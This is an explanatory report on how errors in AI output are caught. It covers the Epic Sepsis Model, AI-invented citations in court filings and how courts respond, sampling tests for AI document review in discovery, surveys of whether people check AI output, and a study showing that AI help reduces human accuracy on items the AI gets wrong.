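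Hospitals have also adopted systems without such evidence. The Epic Sepsis Model warns staff about patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false, according to Sánchez.

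Clinicians could identify false alerts by examining the patients who triggered them. But a missed case produced no alert, and each clinician saw only a few patients at a time. To find the miss rate, a hospital would have to start with the patients who turned out to have sepsis and check whether the model had warned about them. It could do this with old records before switching on the alerts, much as READY tests a review policy on past cases.

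## Invented and misdescribed cases in court filings

Anyone can expose an invented court case in a minute or two, whereas a missed tumour can stay hidden for years. Lawyers support their arguments with *citations*, which refer to earlier decisions and tell the reader where to find them. For example, "678 F. Supp. 3d 443" means page 443 of volume 678 in the third series of the Federal Supplement, a collection of US court decisions. If a chatbot made the case up, the citation leads nowhere or to a different case.

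Courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material that AI fabricated, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). This has happened even though looking up a citation is free on CourtListener, a website run by the non-profit Free Law Project, and judges fine lawyers who cite invented cases and often name those lawyers in published decisions.

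### The first famous case

The problem became widely known in June 2023 through *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline. Two of the lawyers had submitted a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had invented, and they kept defending it after their opponents pointed out that the cases did not exist. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned both, as Hicks recounts.

Castel attached one of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to the decision as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main paid databases of US law, then added the full text of the fake case. They removed it within days. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* more than 260 times, but only one had cited *Varghese*, in a decision disciplining a lawyer.

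### What a count of court decisions can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known database of such cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 2,334 entries by 23 November 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200.

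The recent figures will probably rise, because Charlotin adds decisions as they come to light. The 2026 figures imply 944 cases from earlier years, but the database held only 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin therefore seems to have added more than 200 older decisions since then. Late additions on that scale could shrink the decline, but they would have to be very unevenly spread to reverse it.

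The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It does not include fake citations that nobody looked up, or those that a judge noticed but never mentioned in writing.

The database also can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. The 376 cases in the third quarter would be one in 266 if people wrote 100,000 filings with AI that quarter, or about one in 26,600 if they wrote 10 million.

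Stanford researchers tried to estimate how common AI-assisted filings are by looking for signs of AI in complaints, the documents that open lawsuits, from four county courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that the share of complaints with such signs in Santa Clara County, California, rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. The estimate depends on careful calibration, because one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints under different settings. The figure also can't simply be applied to briefs, which usually cite far more cases than complaints do.

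If AI use is still growing, a falling count suggests that a smaller share of AI-assisted filings contain inventions that courts notice. Lawyers may be checking more, or the models may be producing fewer inventions. But judges may have tired of writing about the problem, or the errors may have become harder to spot.

### Whether newer models invent fewer cases

Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. The most detailed test of the models only partly supports that explanation. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations.

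Around 25% of the citations from early models were fake. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These figures count only cases that did not exist or had the wrong name, so they leave out real cases that the models misdescribed. The test ended before Charlotin's count began to decline, and models released in 2026 may do better.

Even a low rate of fake citations can affect many briefs. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has about a 22% chance of containing at least one fake when 1.23% of citations are fake, and about a 74% chance when 6.57% are. Liu and colleagues found that newer models also cite more cases per document and choose less famous ones, which take longer to verify.

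### Who files them

Most of the people caught have no lawyer. In June 2026, about 60% of Charlotin's US cases involved people representing themselves and 40% involved lawyers, according to UNC Law Library. People without a lawyer often can't afford a legal database and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case.

In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) provisionally classifies 64 of 100 entries as involving people or companies without lawyers, 18 as involving lawyers, and 18 as mixed or unclear. The entries include suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that the figures don't show which group makes more errors. A group can have more entries because it files more documents or because judges look at its citations more closely.

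Most US lawyers caught filing invented or misdescribed cases work alone or in small firms. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 cases from Charlotin's database, with court orders from June 2023 to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public bodies involved, 50% were lawyers practising alone and 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Small practices dominate the US legal profession, so they would account for many of the cases even if they were as careful as large ones, but lawyers who work alone also have no colleague to catch their mistakes.

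The AI tool was named in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, and Westlaw's AI tools in six. Five lawyers were implicated in more than one case, including one whom courts criticized four times in 30 days.

Larger organisations with several layers of review have made the same mistake. In April 2026, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes crimes in England and Wales, decided to continue a case against a child. The written record of the decision cited *R v J*, a 2024 ruling that does not exist, three times. A more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The error was discovered only in October, after the CPS had disclosed the record to the child's lawyers (Bot Mutiny, *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child*, 2026).

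The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" on 29 October but ruled that the error did not affect the outcome. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) notes that the judges did not explain how the citation got into the record. The Guardian reported in November that it understood the source to be an AI answer in an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may not have meant to use AI, and a rule about declaring AI use could easily have missed the error. The CPS had already admitted in July to putting AI-invented cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal.

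The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 court cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between oil companies relied on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge.

### Why lawyers skip a cheap check

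By a rough calculation, looking up citations should pay for itself. If a lawyer whose time costs $300 an hour spends one minute on each of 20 citations, the check costs $100. If the brief has a 74% chance of containing a fake citation and the fine for being caught is $2,500, the check is worthwhile as long as courts catch more than about 5% of the briefs with fakes. Damage to the lawyer's reputation and the client's case makes it worthwhile at even lower rates.

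The calculation only helps lawyers who know that AI tools can make mistakes. In many of Pfefferkorn's cases, the lawyer had not known this. That excuse has become less plausible since 2023, but a lawyer who has used a tool without trouble for months may still believe that its error rate is close to zero.

Liu and colleagues report that other lawyers told courts they had run out of time. Some relied on someone else to check, which is easy to do when several people work on one brief. In a patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers on one side had broken the rules by signing filings that contained invented and misrepresented law. Lawyers, like other people, also tend to trust fluent text.

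### Real cases that do not support the argument

A lawyer who checks that every cited case exists can still mislead the court, because a real case may not support the point it is cited for. This happened in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery.

In January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* filed a brief that one of them had revised with AI. Five days later, their opponents reported that it contained fake citations, made-up quotations and invented legal principles. The plaintiffs filed a correction the next day. The judge, Lori Will (2026), found that the correction had removed the quotation marks from the false statements but kept the statements.

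One of these briefs cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, a real decision from 2002. According to the brief, Delaware courts recognise that people who manage a company almost always have financial interests that match the company's. The decision is about using corporate money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea.

Correcting the sentence by removing its quotation marks made the error harder to find. A reader could have searched the decision for the quoted words and seen within a minute that they were missing. Now the reader has to understand the decision well enough to know that the idea isn't there either.

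The lawyer who signed the brief chaired the AI subcommittee of a large law firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, and was leading a trial of the tool (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*). A junior lawyer and a paralegal were supposed to check the citations, and the signer filed the brief without personally verifying them. In the July order, Will held that a lawyer cannot delegate this duty to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

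On 13 November, Will ordered the signer to pay $2,500. The firm was not held jointly responsible because its policy already required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed training on AI ethics. The signer's clients had won the fee dispute in February.

Reading cases takes far longer than looking them up. If a lawyer spends 15 minutes reading the relevant part of each of 20 decisions, the check costs $1,500 at the same hourly rate. Even if the brief is certain to misdescribe a case, the chance of being fined must be above 60% for a $2,500 fine alone to justify that cost. Courts are also less likely to notice a misdescription than a case that doesn't exist. The fine therefore gives lawyers a good reason to look up citations but a much weaker one to read the cases. Reading them also shows the lawyer whether the argument will work, which may matter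 more to the client than any fine.

AI tools that search a legal database before answering should cite fewer nonexistent cases, but they can still misstate the cases they find. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which such tools, including some from Westlaw and Lexis, hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. Some vendors had advertised their products as free of hallucinations. The tools have changed since then, so those rates are now mainly of historical interest.

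The 6.57% for GPT-5.1 is a share of citations, whereas the earlier figures are shares of answers, so comparing them does not show whether accuracy has improved. The legal AI company Harvey tested AI-written briefs on more than their citations. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes needlessly conceded points, dropped strong arguments or relied on rulings that another court had set aside. Checking that every cited case exists would not catch any of these problems.

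### How serious the problem is

Charlotin told Robert that hallucinations are not a major problem because "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". Charlotin had earlier said it was reasonable to accept the fake cases in return for the efficiency and access to justice that AI brings.

Many judges are less relaxed about these errors. In Texas, Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which had come from the other side. She complained that her court, one of the busiest in the country, had few resources to spare for finding AI errors. In New York, Judge Lee Dunst had to research how courts punish AI misuse instead of settling a routine procedural question. At the end of 2025, Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that the problem was "metastasizing in size".

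Charlotin is right that the known cases are few compared with the work of the world's courts. If each of the 1,390 decisions logged so far for 2026 took a court an extra 20 hours, the total would be about 28,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 14 people, spread across dozens of countries.

However, this estimate leaves out the time that clerks and opposing lawyers spend checking citations that turn out to be real. Once a court knows that any brief might cite an invented case, it has to check more briefs. The burden also falls on people who had no part in the error. An Illinois court ordered a firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that had discovered their fake citations, but an opponent who can't afford a lawyer may never discover such citations.

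An error can do more damage in a judgment than in a filing, and at least two US federal judges have published rulings that contained AI errors. In November 2026, a New York state senator introduced a bill that would make it misconduct for a judge to rely knowingly or recklessly on fabricated law. Brinsa notes that the bill also covers materially false descriptions of real decisions.

### What fines can do

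Under US court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing already certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments rest on existing law. A court can punish any kind of error under these rules, but only after someone finds it. Fines improve later filings only if they persuade other lawyers to check their work.

Early fines were usually between $1,500 and $5,000. Courts have since imposed much larger fines, and some have added other penalties. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes a case in which a federal court in Oregon fined a lawyer $15,500, struck the briefs from the record and permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims. The court calculated the fine with a formula based on the fake citations and quotations.

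Penalties and the number of cases both rose in 2025, so higher fines did not stop the growth at first. They may have contributed to the decline in 2026, but better AI could have produced the same decline.

The punishment also depends heavily on what a lawyer does after being caught. In August 2026, Judge Jennifer Choe-Groves (2026) declined to sanction a lawyer who understood the gravity of filing AI errors. The Oregon court found that its lawyer was not candid or apologetic enough. In another Delaware federal case, three lawyers broke professional rules but only two received $3,000 sanctions, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

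Leniency for honest lawyers encourages them to admit errors quickly, which saves everyone time, but it also gives them less reason to look for errors before filing. Harsh penalties can give lawyers a reason to hide what happened. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who blamed fabricated quotations on a draft filed by mistake and did not mention AI. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that the prosecutor had knowingly violated the duty of candour.

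Fines do little to deter people without lawyers, who may go to court once in their lives and never hear that others were sanctioned. Many of their cases in Charlotin's database ended in a warning.

### What signed promises can do

Some courts require people to certify that they have checked their citations. In May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules to require filers to verify that their legal authorities exist and are accurately cited. The accuracy requirement covers misquotations and perhaps misdescriptions of real cases, which a requirement to verify only that the cases exist would not.

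A promise that citations have been checked is most useful for people who don't know that AI invents cases, because they learn from the form what to check. It is less useful for someone who believes they have already checked. In *An v. Archblock*, a 2025 Delaware case, a man without a lawyer insisted that he had confirmed every citation in an AI-drafted motion, but he was wrong, according to the law firm Morris James (2025). The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) warned him and ordered him to attach a certification to every future filing.

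A special certificate mostly repeats what a lawyer's signature already means. Pfefferkorn suggests requiring one from every lawyer in every case, but expects some to sign it and still file a brief containing AI errors.

### What automatic checkers can do

Software can check citations even if the author forgets to. Free Law Project offers developers a service that compares all the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its records and flags those it can't find. A person then has to investigate the flagged citations, since a real decision may be missing from the collection.

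Software can find the other kinds of error only if it can read. Liu and colleagues tested AI checkers on 1,300 passages, most from real briefs filed before ChatGPT existed. They planted errors in half of the passages from briefs and added 300 statements by older AI models about what a case had decided. The table shows their results for GPT-5, which could search legal databases, and the simplest way for a person to catch each error.

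| Error | How a person can catch it | Share caught by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| **The case does not exist** | Look up the citation | Reliably caught |
| **The name and reference belong to different cases** | Look up the citation and compare the names | Reliably caught |
| **The page number is wrong** | Read the cited page | 52.8% |
| **The quotation is altered** | Search the decision for the quoted words | 95.2% |
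| **The case is misdescribed** | Read the decision | 83.2% |
| **Another court has overturned the case** | Use a citator, a service that tracks later rulings on a case | Not tested |

Overall, GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55%, which implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were wrong. The share of false alarms would probably be higher in an ordinary brief with fewer errors than the test material.

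False alarms are tolerable here if they only lead a lawyer to read a case the lawyer should have read anyway. Missed errors are more dangerous. GPT-5 missed about one misdescription in six, and a lawyer who takes a clean result as proof might file those without checking them. Newer models may catch more, but they can't check decisions they can't access. Some of the checker's failures came from missing page numbers or cases it could not easily obtain. People without lawyers face the same obstacle when they try to check citations by hand.

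The checker also found citation errors in briefs filed with state supreme courts before chatbots came into use, so a good checker would improve briefs written without AI as well.

Courts can make misdescriptions easier to find by insisting on exact page references. A federal court in Ohio warned a lawyer in 2024 that it would disregard citations without them, as Liu and colleagues note. An opponent can start with the cited page, whereas without a page reference they may have to read an entire 30-page decision to show that it doesn't support the argument.

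## Document review in lawsuits, checked by sampling

A lawyer can look up every case in a brief that cites 20, but preparing for a large trial may require sorting a million emails and files, too many to check one by one. Lawyers can let software sort them and measure its errors on a random sample. The law does not demand a perfect search, so the software can make thousands of errors and still be acceptable.

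### What each side has to hand over

US lawsuits include a stage called *discovery*, in which each side can demand documents from the other. A party must hand over documents that are relevant to a claim or defence, as long as the effort is proportionate to the case. It may withhold *privileged* documents, such as confidential advice from its lawyers. A lawyer signs the response to certify that it is reasonable.

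Most of the expense comes from deciding which documents are relevant. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues cite a 2012 survey in which this work made up about 73% of the cost of producing electronic documents. In one case, handling 322,524 documents from start to finish, including the lawyers' review, cost $791,700, or about $2.45 each.

Software can do the sorting in several ways:

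- **Training on a sample.** Lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant. A program learns which language patterns go with each label and scores the rest. Lawyers then read only the documents with high scores.
- **Continuous learning.** The program keeps learning as people work and moves the most promising documents to the front of the queue. People stop when few relevant ones turn up.
- **Written instructions.** A lawyer describes what counts as relevant, and a language model applies the description to each document. The lawyer tests the instructions on a sample and revises them before using them on the whole collection.

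### Measuring the errors

*Recall*, called sensitivity in cancer screening, is the share of all relevant documents that the review finds. If it is low, the opponent is deprived of evidence. *Precision* is the share of documents marked relevant that really are relevant. If it is low, people have to read or hand over many irrelevant documents.

Precision is easy to estimate by reading a sample of the documents marked relevant. Recall is harder, because nobody knows how many relevant documents the software has missed. Lawyers can estimate that number with an *elusion test*, in which people read a random sample of the discarded documents. The *elusion rate* is the share of discarded documents that are relevant.

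Suppose software marks 60,000 of 1,000,000 documents as relevant, with 80% precision. Lawyers read 2,400 of the 940,000 discarded documents and find 12 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.5%. That implies about 4,700 missed relevant documents among the 940,000.

| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marked relevant** | 48,000 | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| **Discarded** | about 4,700 | about 935,300 | 940,000 |

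The software found 48,000 of about 52,700 relevant documents, so its recall was about 91%. Because the sample contained only twelve missed documents, the true number missed could plausibly be from about 2,400 to 8,200. The 95% range for recall is therefore roughly 85% to 95%, if the precision figure is exact.

At 40 documents an hour, reading the sample takes 60 hours, while reading the whole collection would take 25,000. The sample contains only 12 of the 4,700 missed documents, so its catch rate for individual errors is close to zero. The lawyers use it to judge whether the software's work is good enough to use. If recall is too low, they can revise the instructions and run the software again.

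A low elusion rate does not guarantee high recall. In the example, an elusion rate of 3% would mean 28,200 missed documents and a recall of only 63%. If 2% of a collection is relevant, a program that discards everything has an elusion rate of 2% and a recall of zero.

Ahmadia and colleagues also point out that estimating recall to within five percentage points takes a sample with about 385 relevant documents. A common mistake is to think that 385 documents of any kind are enough. In the example, about 5% of the collection is relevant, so lawyers would have to read about 7,300 documents drawn from the whole collection.

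### How courts came to accept software

Lawyers have overestimated how thoroughly people find relevant documents. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, experienced legal staff believed that their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found only about 20%.

*Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) is the best-known comparison with human reviewers. It used results from a 2009 research competition on searching legal documents. Two teams that combined software with human judgement did better than people would have done by reading the whole collection. Across the topics compared, recall with software ranged from 69.2%, where precision was highest, to 86.5%, where precision was lowest. Human assessors missed between 20% and 75% of the relevant documents. Other teams' software might not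 have done as well, but the results undermined the idea that reading everything was the safest method.

In 2012, *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* became the first case in which a US court expressly approved machine learning for document review. The judge relied on the safeguards around the software, including quality checks at the end. In 2015, the court in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* called it "black letter law" that a party may use such software.

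Disputes then shifted to how parties should test the results. In a 2018 case about airline prices, the test figures showed serious flaws in one party's review. In a 2025 case about insulin prices, both sides accepted that the software needed testing but disagreed about which documents the test should cover.

### How well language models do

The law firm Redgrave published a detailed comparison in June 2026, using 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. Deciding which documents were relevant required difficult legal judgement, because a relevant document had to show that a company had followed, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules on marketing drugs and controlled substances.

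One review used Relativity aiR, a tool built on language models. In the other, 24 people worked with older software that learned from their decisions. An expert then labelled a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the AI's answers, and found that 73 were relevant. The table combines figures from *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) and *Results Are In*, a summary by Keeling, one of the study's authors.

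| | Language model | People with older software |
|---|---|---|
| **Recall (95% range)** | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| **Precision (95% range)** | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| **Elusion rate** | 1% | 3% |
| **Human working time** | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The 18 hours don't include time for people to read the documents the AI selected. Given its recall and precision, the AI must have marked about 22% of the collection as relevant, or roughly 10,000 documents. Reading all of those at 40 an hour before handing them over would take another 250 hours, bringing the total to about 268 hours, still far less than 1,123.

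Cormack and Grossman object that the study compared the language model's selections alone with the older software's selections after human review. The older software gave the human team about 97% of the relevant documents, but the team rejected about a third of them. When the same people's decisions filter the language model's selections, its recall drops to 59.5%. Cormack and Grossman also trained another program on 2,000 of the team's decisions and got results similar to aiR's. Both sides have a stake in the argument, since Cormack and Grossman developed that program's method and Keeling's summary appears on the website of the company that sells aiR.

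Vendors report higher figures. Syllo, which sells an AI review system, announced in March 2025 that its last ten reviews had averaged an estimated 97.8% recall and 79.7% precision. Companies can choose which results to publish, and some collections are much easier to sort than others, so a party that wants to know the recall of its review has to measure it on its own documents.

### A test that missed the errors

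The human team in the Redgrave study also ran a standard check on the documents it had set aside. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that this check put recall at 100%, although the random sample of the whole collection put it at 64%. The check could not detect relevant documents that a reviewer had wrongly rejected, and the software also learned from those mistakes.

To avoid this problem, a party should sample everything it doesn't plan to hand over, whether a program or a person rejected it. That includes documents removed by a keyword search before the AI sees them. If the keywords keep 80% of the relevant documents and the AI finds 90% of those, overall recall is only 72%. A sample drawn only from the documents the AI rejected would not reveal the loss from the keywords.

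### What the opponent can see

The party that runs the test may benefit when damaging documents stay hidden, because missing them mainly hurts its opponent. The opponent's ability to object therefore gives that party a reason to test properly. How much the opponent can learn about the test depends largely on what the two sides agreed in advance.

As of January 2026, no court had declared it reasonable to let a language model decide which documents are relevant, according to Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026). A June ruling in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* came close. LinkedIn first narrowed the collection with 25 keyword searches, then let the AI tool aiR make the final decisions while people checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs did not challenge the use of AI itself (DLA Piper, 2026), so the court did not have to decide whether it was acceptable.

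The plaintiffs asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of human reviewers. The judge refused because LinkedIn had already made the disclosures that the parties' agreement required, and the plaintiffs had not identified a specific fault in its production. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) concludes that parties who want such figures should negotiate for them early. Otherwise, an opponent needs other evidence of a fault, such as a reply to an email that was not produced, before it can see the figures that could best reveal one.

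Two days after *Schulte*, another judge in the same district was more willing to let an opponent examine the review process. The Federal Trade Commission had objected to the scope of Uber's production. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents its reviewers had marked irrelevant.

In July, the parties in *James v. Cerebras*, a group of authors' copyright case against an AI company, agreed to far more disclosure. A party that uses AI for review must disclose its instructions to the AI and report recall, precision and elusion. It must also sample the discarded documents with a margin of error of two percentage points, which takes about 2,400 documents, as in the example above. If the elusion rate exceeds 3%, the parties must meet and the reviewing party must take corrective measures.

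The requirement to report recall is a better protection than the 3% limit on elusion. In the example, 3% elusion means 63% recall, which is below the 70% to 80% that lawyers have generally been able to defend, according to Twigger in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*. Twigger nevertheless calls the limit aggressive. The human team in the Redgrave study would also have just met the limit, despite missing more than a third of the relevant documents.

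### Where sampling fails

Sampling works well when many similar documents have to meet one agreed standard and missing any one of them usually does little harm, but it works poorly when a single document could decide the case. If the decisive email is as easy to find as any other relevant document, the software in the example has about a 9% chance of missing it. If the software misses it, the sample of 2,400 has about a one in 400 chance of including it.

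Lawyers can judge how important the missed documents in the sample are as well as count them, as the court's testing procedure called for in a 2023 case against Walgreens. A party that knows who made a disputed decision can also have people read all of that person's messages from the weeks before and after it.

Disclosing a privileged document is harder to undo than discarding a relevant one. Suppose 1,000 of the 60,000 documents marked relevant are privileged and the review catches 98% of them. The other 20 go to the opponent. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) explains that under the *Cerebras* order, producing a privileged document does not waive the privilege. But an opponent who has read the document still knows what it contains.

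The *Cerebras* agreement also requires people to confirm the AI's decisions about privilege. If they look only at documents that the AI has marked as privileged, they will catch documents it wrongly withheld but miss privileged ones that it is about to disclose. It would be safer to disclose a document that a lawyer wrote or received only after a person has read it.

Disagreement about relevance makes the measurements uncertain. Cormack and Grossman found that the Redgrave expert and the human team agreed on only 32% of the documents that either considered relevant. In earlier studies, the overlap between professional reviewers was 16% to 35%. Even when one expert repeated a review, the overlap with the first review was only 60% to 81%.

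Small differences in judgement can have a large effect when relevant documents are rare. In the example, a reader who wrongly marks one in 200 irrelevant documents as relevant would mark about 12 in the discarded sample even if the software had missed nothing. A second reader can recheck those 12 quickly, but would have to reread the other 2,388 to find any relevant documents the first reader overlooked.

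Showing readers the AI's reasoning may not settle who is right when they disagree with it. The Redgrave expert reread 151 documents that the AI had marked relevant and the expert had not, this time with the AI's explanations, and changed ten decisions. Cameron points out that nobody tested whether the AI had corrected the expert or merely persuaded them. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that readers label the sample before seeing the software's decisions, then review any disagreements and keep a record of every change.

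These methods measure yes-or-no decisions, but lawyers also use AI to summarise documents and build timelines of events. Cameron notes that the Redgrave study tested none of that work, and that there is no simple answer key for a timeline. A timeline can cite the right email and still misstate what the email means, so a good recall figure is no reason to trust a timeline without reading the emails behind it.

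## Whether people check AI output and catch its errors

The share of AI errors that people catch depends on how often they check and on how many of the errors they find when they do. Most surveys cover only how often people check. If errors are equally common in checked and unchecked outputs, a worker who checks 70% of outputs and finds 30% of the errors in them catches 21% of all errors. Checking every output would raise that to 30%, while finding twice as many errors in the same outputs would raise it to 42%. Lawyers can estimate how many relevant documents they are missing by sampling the ones they discard. People who use AI for emails, reports and research rarely take a similar sample, so they don't know what share of errors they catch.

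### How often people say they check

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans by Google and the Ad Council, a US non-profit that runs public-information campaigns. In the survey, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. When asked to describe in their own words whether, why and how they check its results, about 75% of those who answered said they check at least sometimes.

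That figure represents 669 of 890 usable answers. More than a third of the full sample did not use generative AI. Only 13% of those who answered said they always check, while 24% said they rarely or never do. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with another source, such as a search engine. About one in nine said they check when something looks suspicious, which is a poor way to catch errors that look plausible.

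The Conway Daily Sun's *Two-thirds of workers don't always check what AI tells them* describes a September 2026 survey of 500 employed Americans who use AI at work. The survey asked how often they independently verify an answer before acting on it or passing it along, and 94% said at least sometimes, more than in the Google survey. Kolmogorov Law's *Half of U.S. Workers Know They Would Be Personally Liable* (2026) announced the result as two-thirds of workers not always checking. That seems to show less checking than the Google survey because Google's headline figure counts everyone who ever checks, while this one counts everyone who ever fails to. The sponsor is a law firm, which may explain the emphasis on liability.

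Survey results also depend on how the answers are grouped. *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* (2026) reports a survey of more than 1,000 employed Americans by Resume Now, a company that offers a résumé builder. Its figure of 35% combines workers who check "rarely" with those who check "only occasionally". In the law firm's survey, only 6% answered "rarely or never", but adding those who answered "sometimes" brings the total to 32%, close to Resume Now's figure. Students who use AI report checking its output less than workers do, according to Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content*, although 85% of them had found problems in it.

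| Survey | Always check | Usually check | Lowest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US public, own words** (Google and Ad Council) | 13% | no such category | 24% rarely or not at all |
| **US workers** (Resume Now) | 40% | 25% | 35% rarely or only occasionally |
| **US workers who use AI** (Kolmogorov Law) | 35% | 33% | 6% rarely or never |
| **Students who use AI** (Times Higher Education) | 15% | 28% | 19% rarely or never |

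Press coverage varies even more. *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (Cawley, October 2026) reported that barely any workers verify what AI tells them. A survey by the company UnlikelyAI, published on the British recruitment site Onrec, suggests the opposite. Its respondents estimated that employees in their organisations use AI for 2 hours 41 minutes a week and spend another 2 hours 30 minutes checking or redoing what it produces. The respondents were guessing how other people spend their time, and the second figure includes time spent redoing work as well as checking it.

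### Why these answers mislead

People may use the word "check" for anything from rereading a paragraph to looking up every figure. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* that some business leaders use one AI to check the output of another. A manager who does that can truthfully say in a survey that every output is checked, even if no person checks it.

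Workers who say they always check AI answers don't seem to behave very differently from the rest. In the law firm's survey, 42% of all workers admitted going ahead with an answer they suspected was wrong, because it was quicker or because the AI sounded sure. Among the 173 who said they always check, 40% admitted this. They were also about as likely as everyone else to report that a wrong AI answer had caused a problem at work.

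Workers who hide their AI use from a manager may also overstate how carefully they check its output. More than half of employees in Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* said they had avoided revealing that they used AI and had presented its content as their own.

Records of what people do with the output are only slightly more informative. In a survey by the research group Epoch AI, workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or redid 5%. As with doctors' notes, a lack of edits doesn't show whether anyone read the output closely.

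People can also fail to notice that they have stopped checking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted output without evaluating it. Some did so deliberately because the task was unimportant or they were in a hurry. Others realised only afterwards that they had not checked. One participant became careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

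The researchers then watched 36 people supervise a coding agent, recording where they looked, what they clicked and typed, and signs of stress such as heart rate. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, even though many had done some checking. Some ran generic checks that could not expose the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it, so a log that counted only activity could have made them look like careful reviewers.

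### What AI help does to a person's judgement

The best recent evidence on whether people catch AI errors comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026). It studied tasks that matter for supervising AI, such as checking facts, spotting deception and judging whether an agent's plan is safe. The study collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 items with known answers. A committee of three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the committee's.

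Without help, committees were right on 62.5% of items. Claude Sonnet alone was right on 65.3%, but it made different mistakes. The researchers then gave people a Sonnet assistant that showed up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order and without the assistant's confidence in them, so that people would not simply pick the one it rated most likely.

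Committee accuracy fell only slightly overall, to 61.7%, but on items that Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The table shows these percentages as correct answers per 1,000 items.

| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| **Sonnet is right (653 items)** | 498 | 546 |
| **Sonnet is wrong (347 items)** | 127 | 71 |
| **All 1,000 items** | 625 | 617 |

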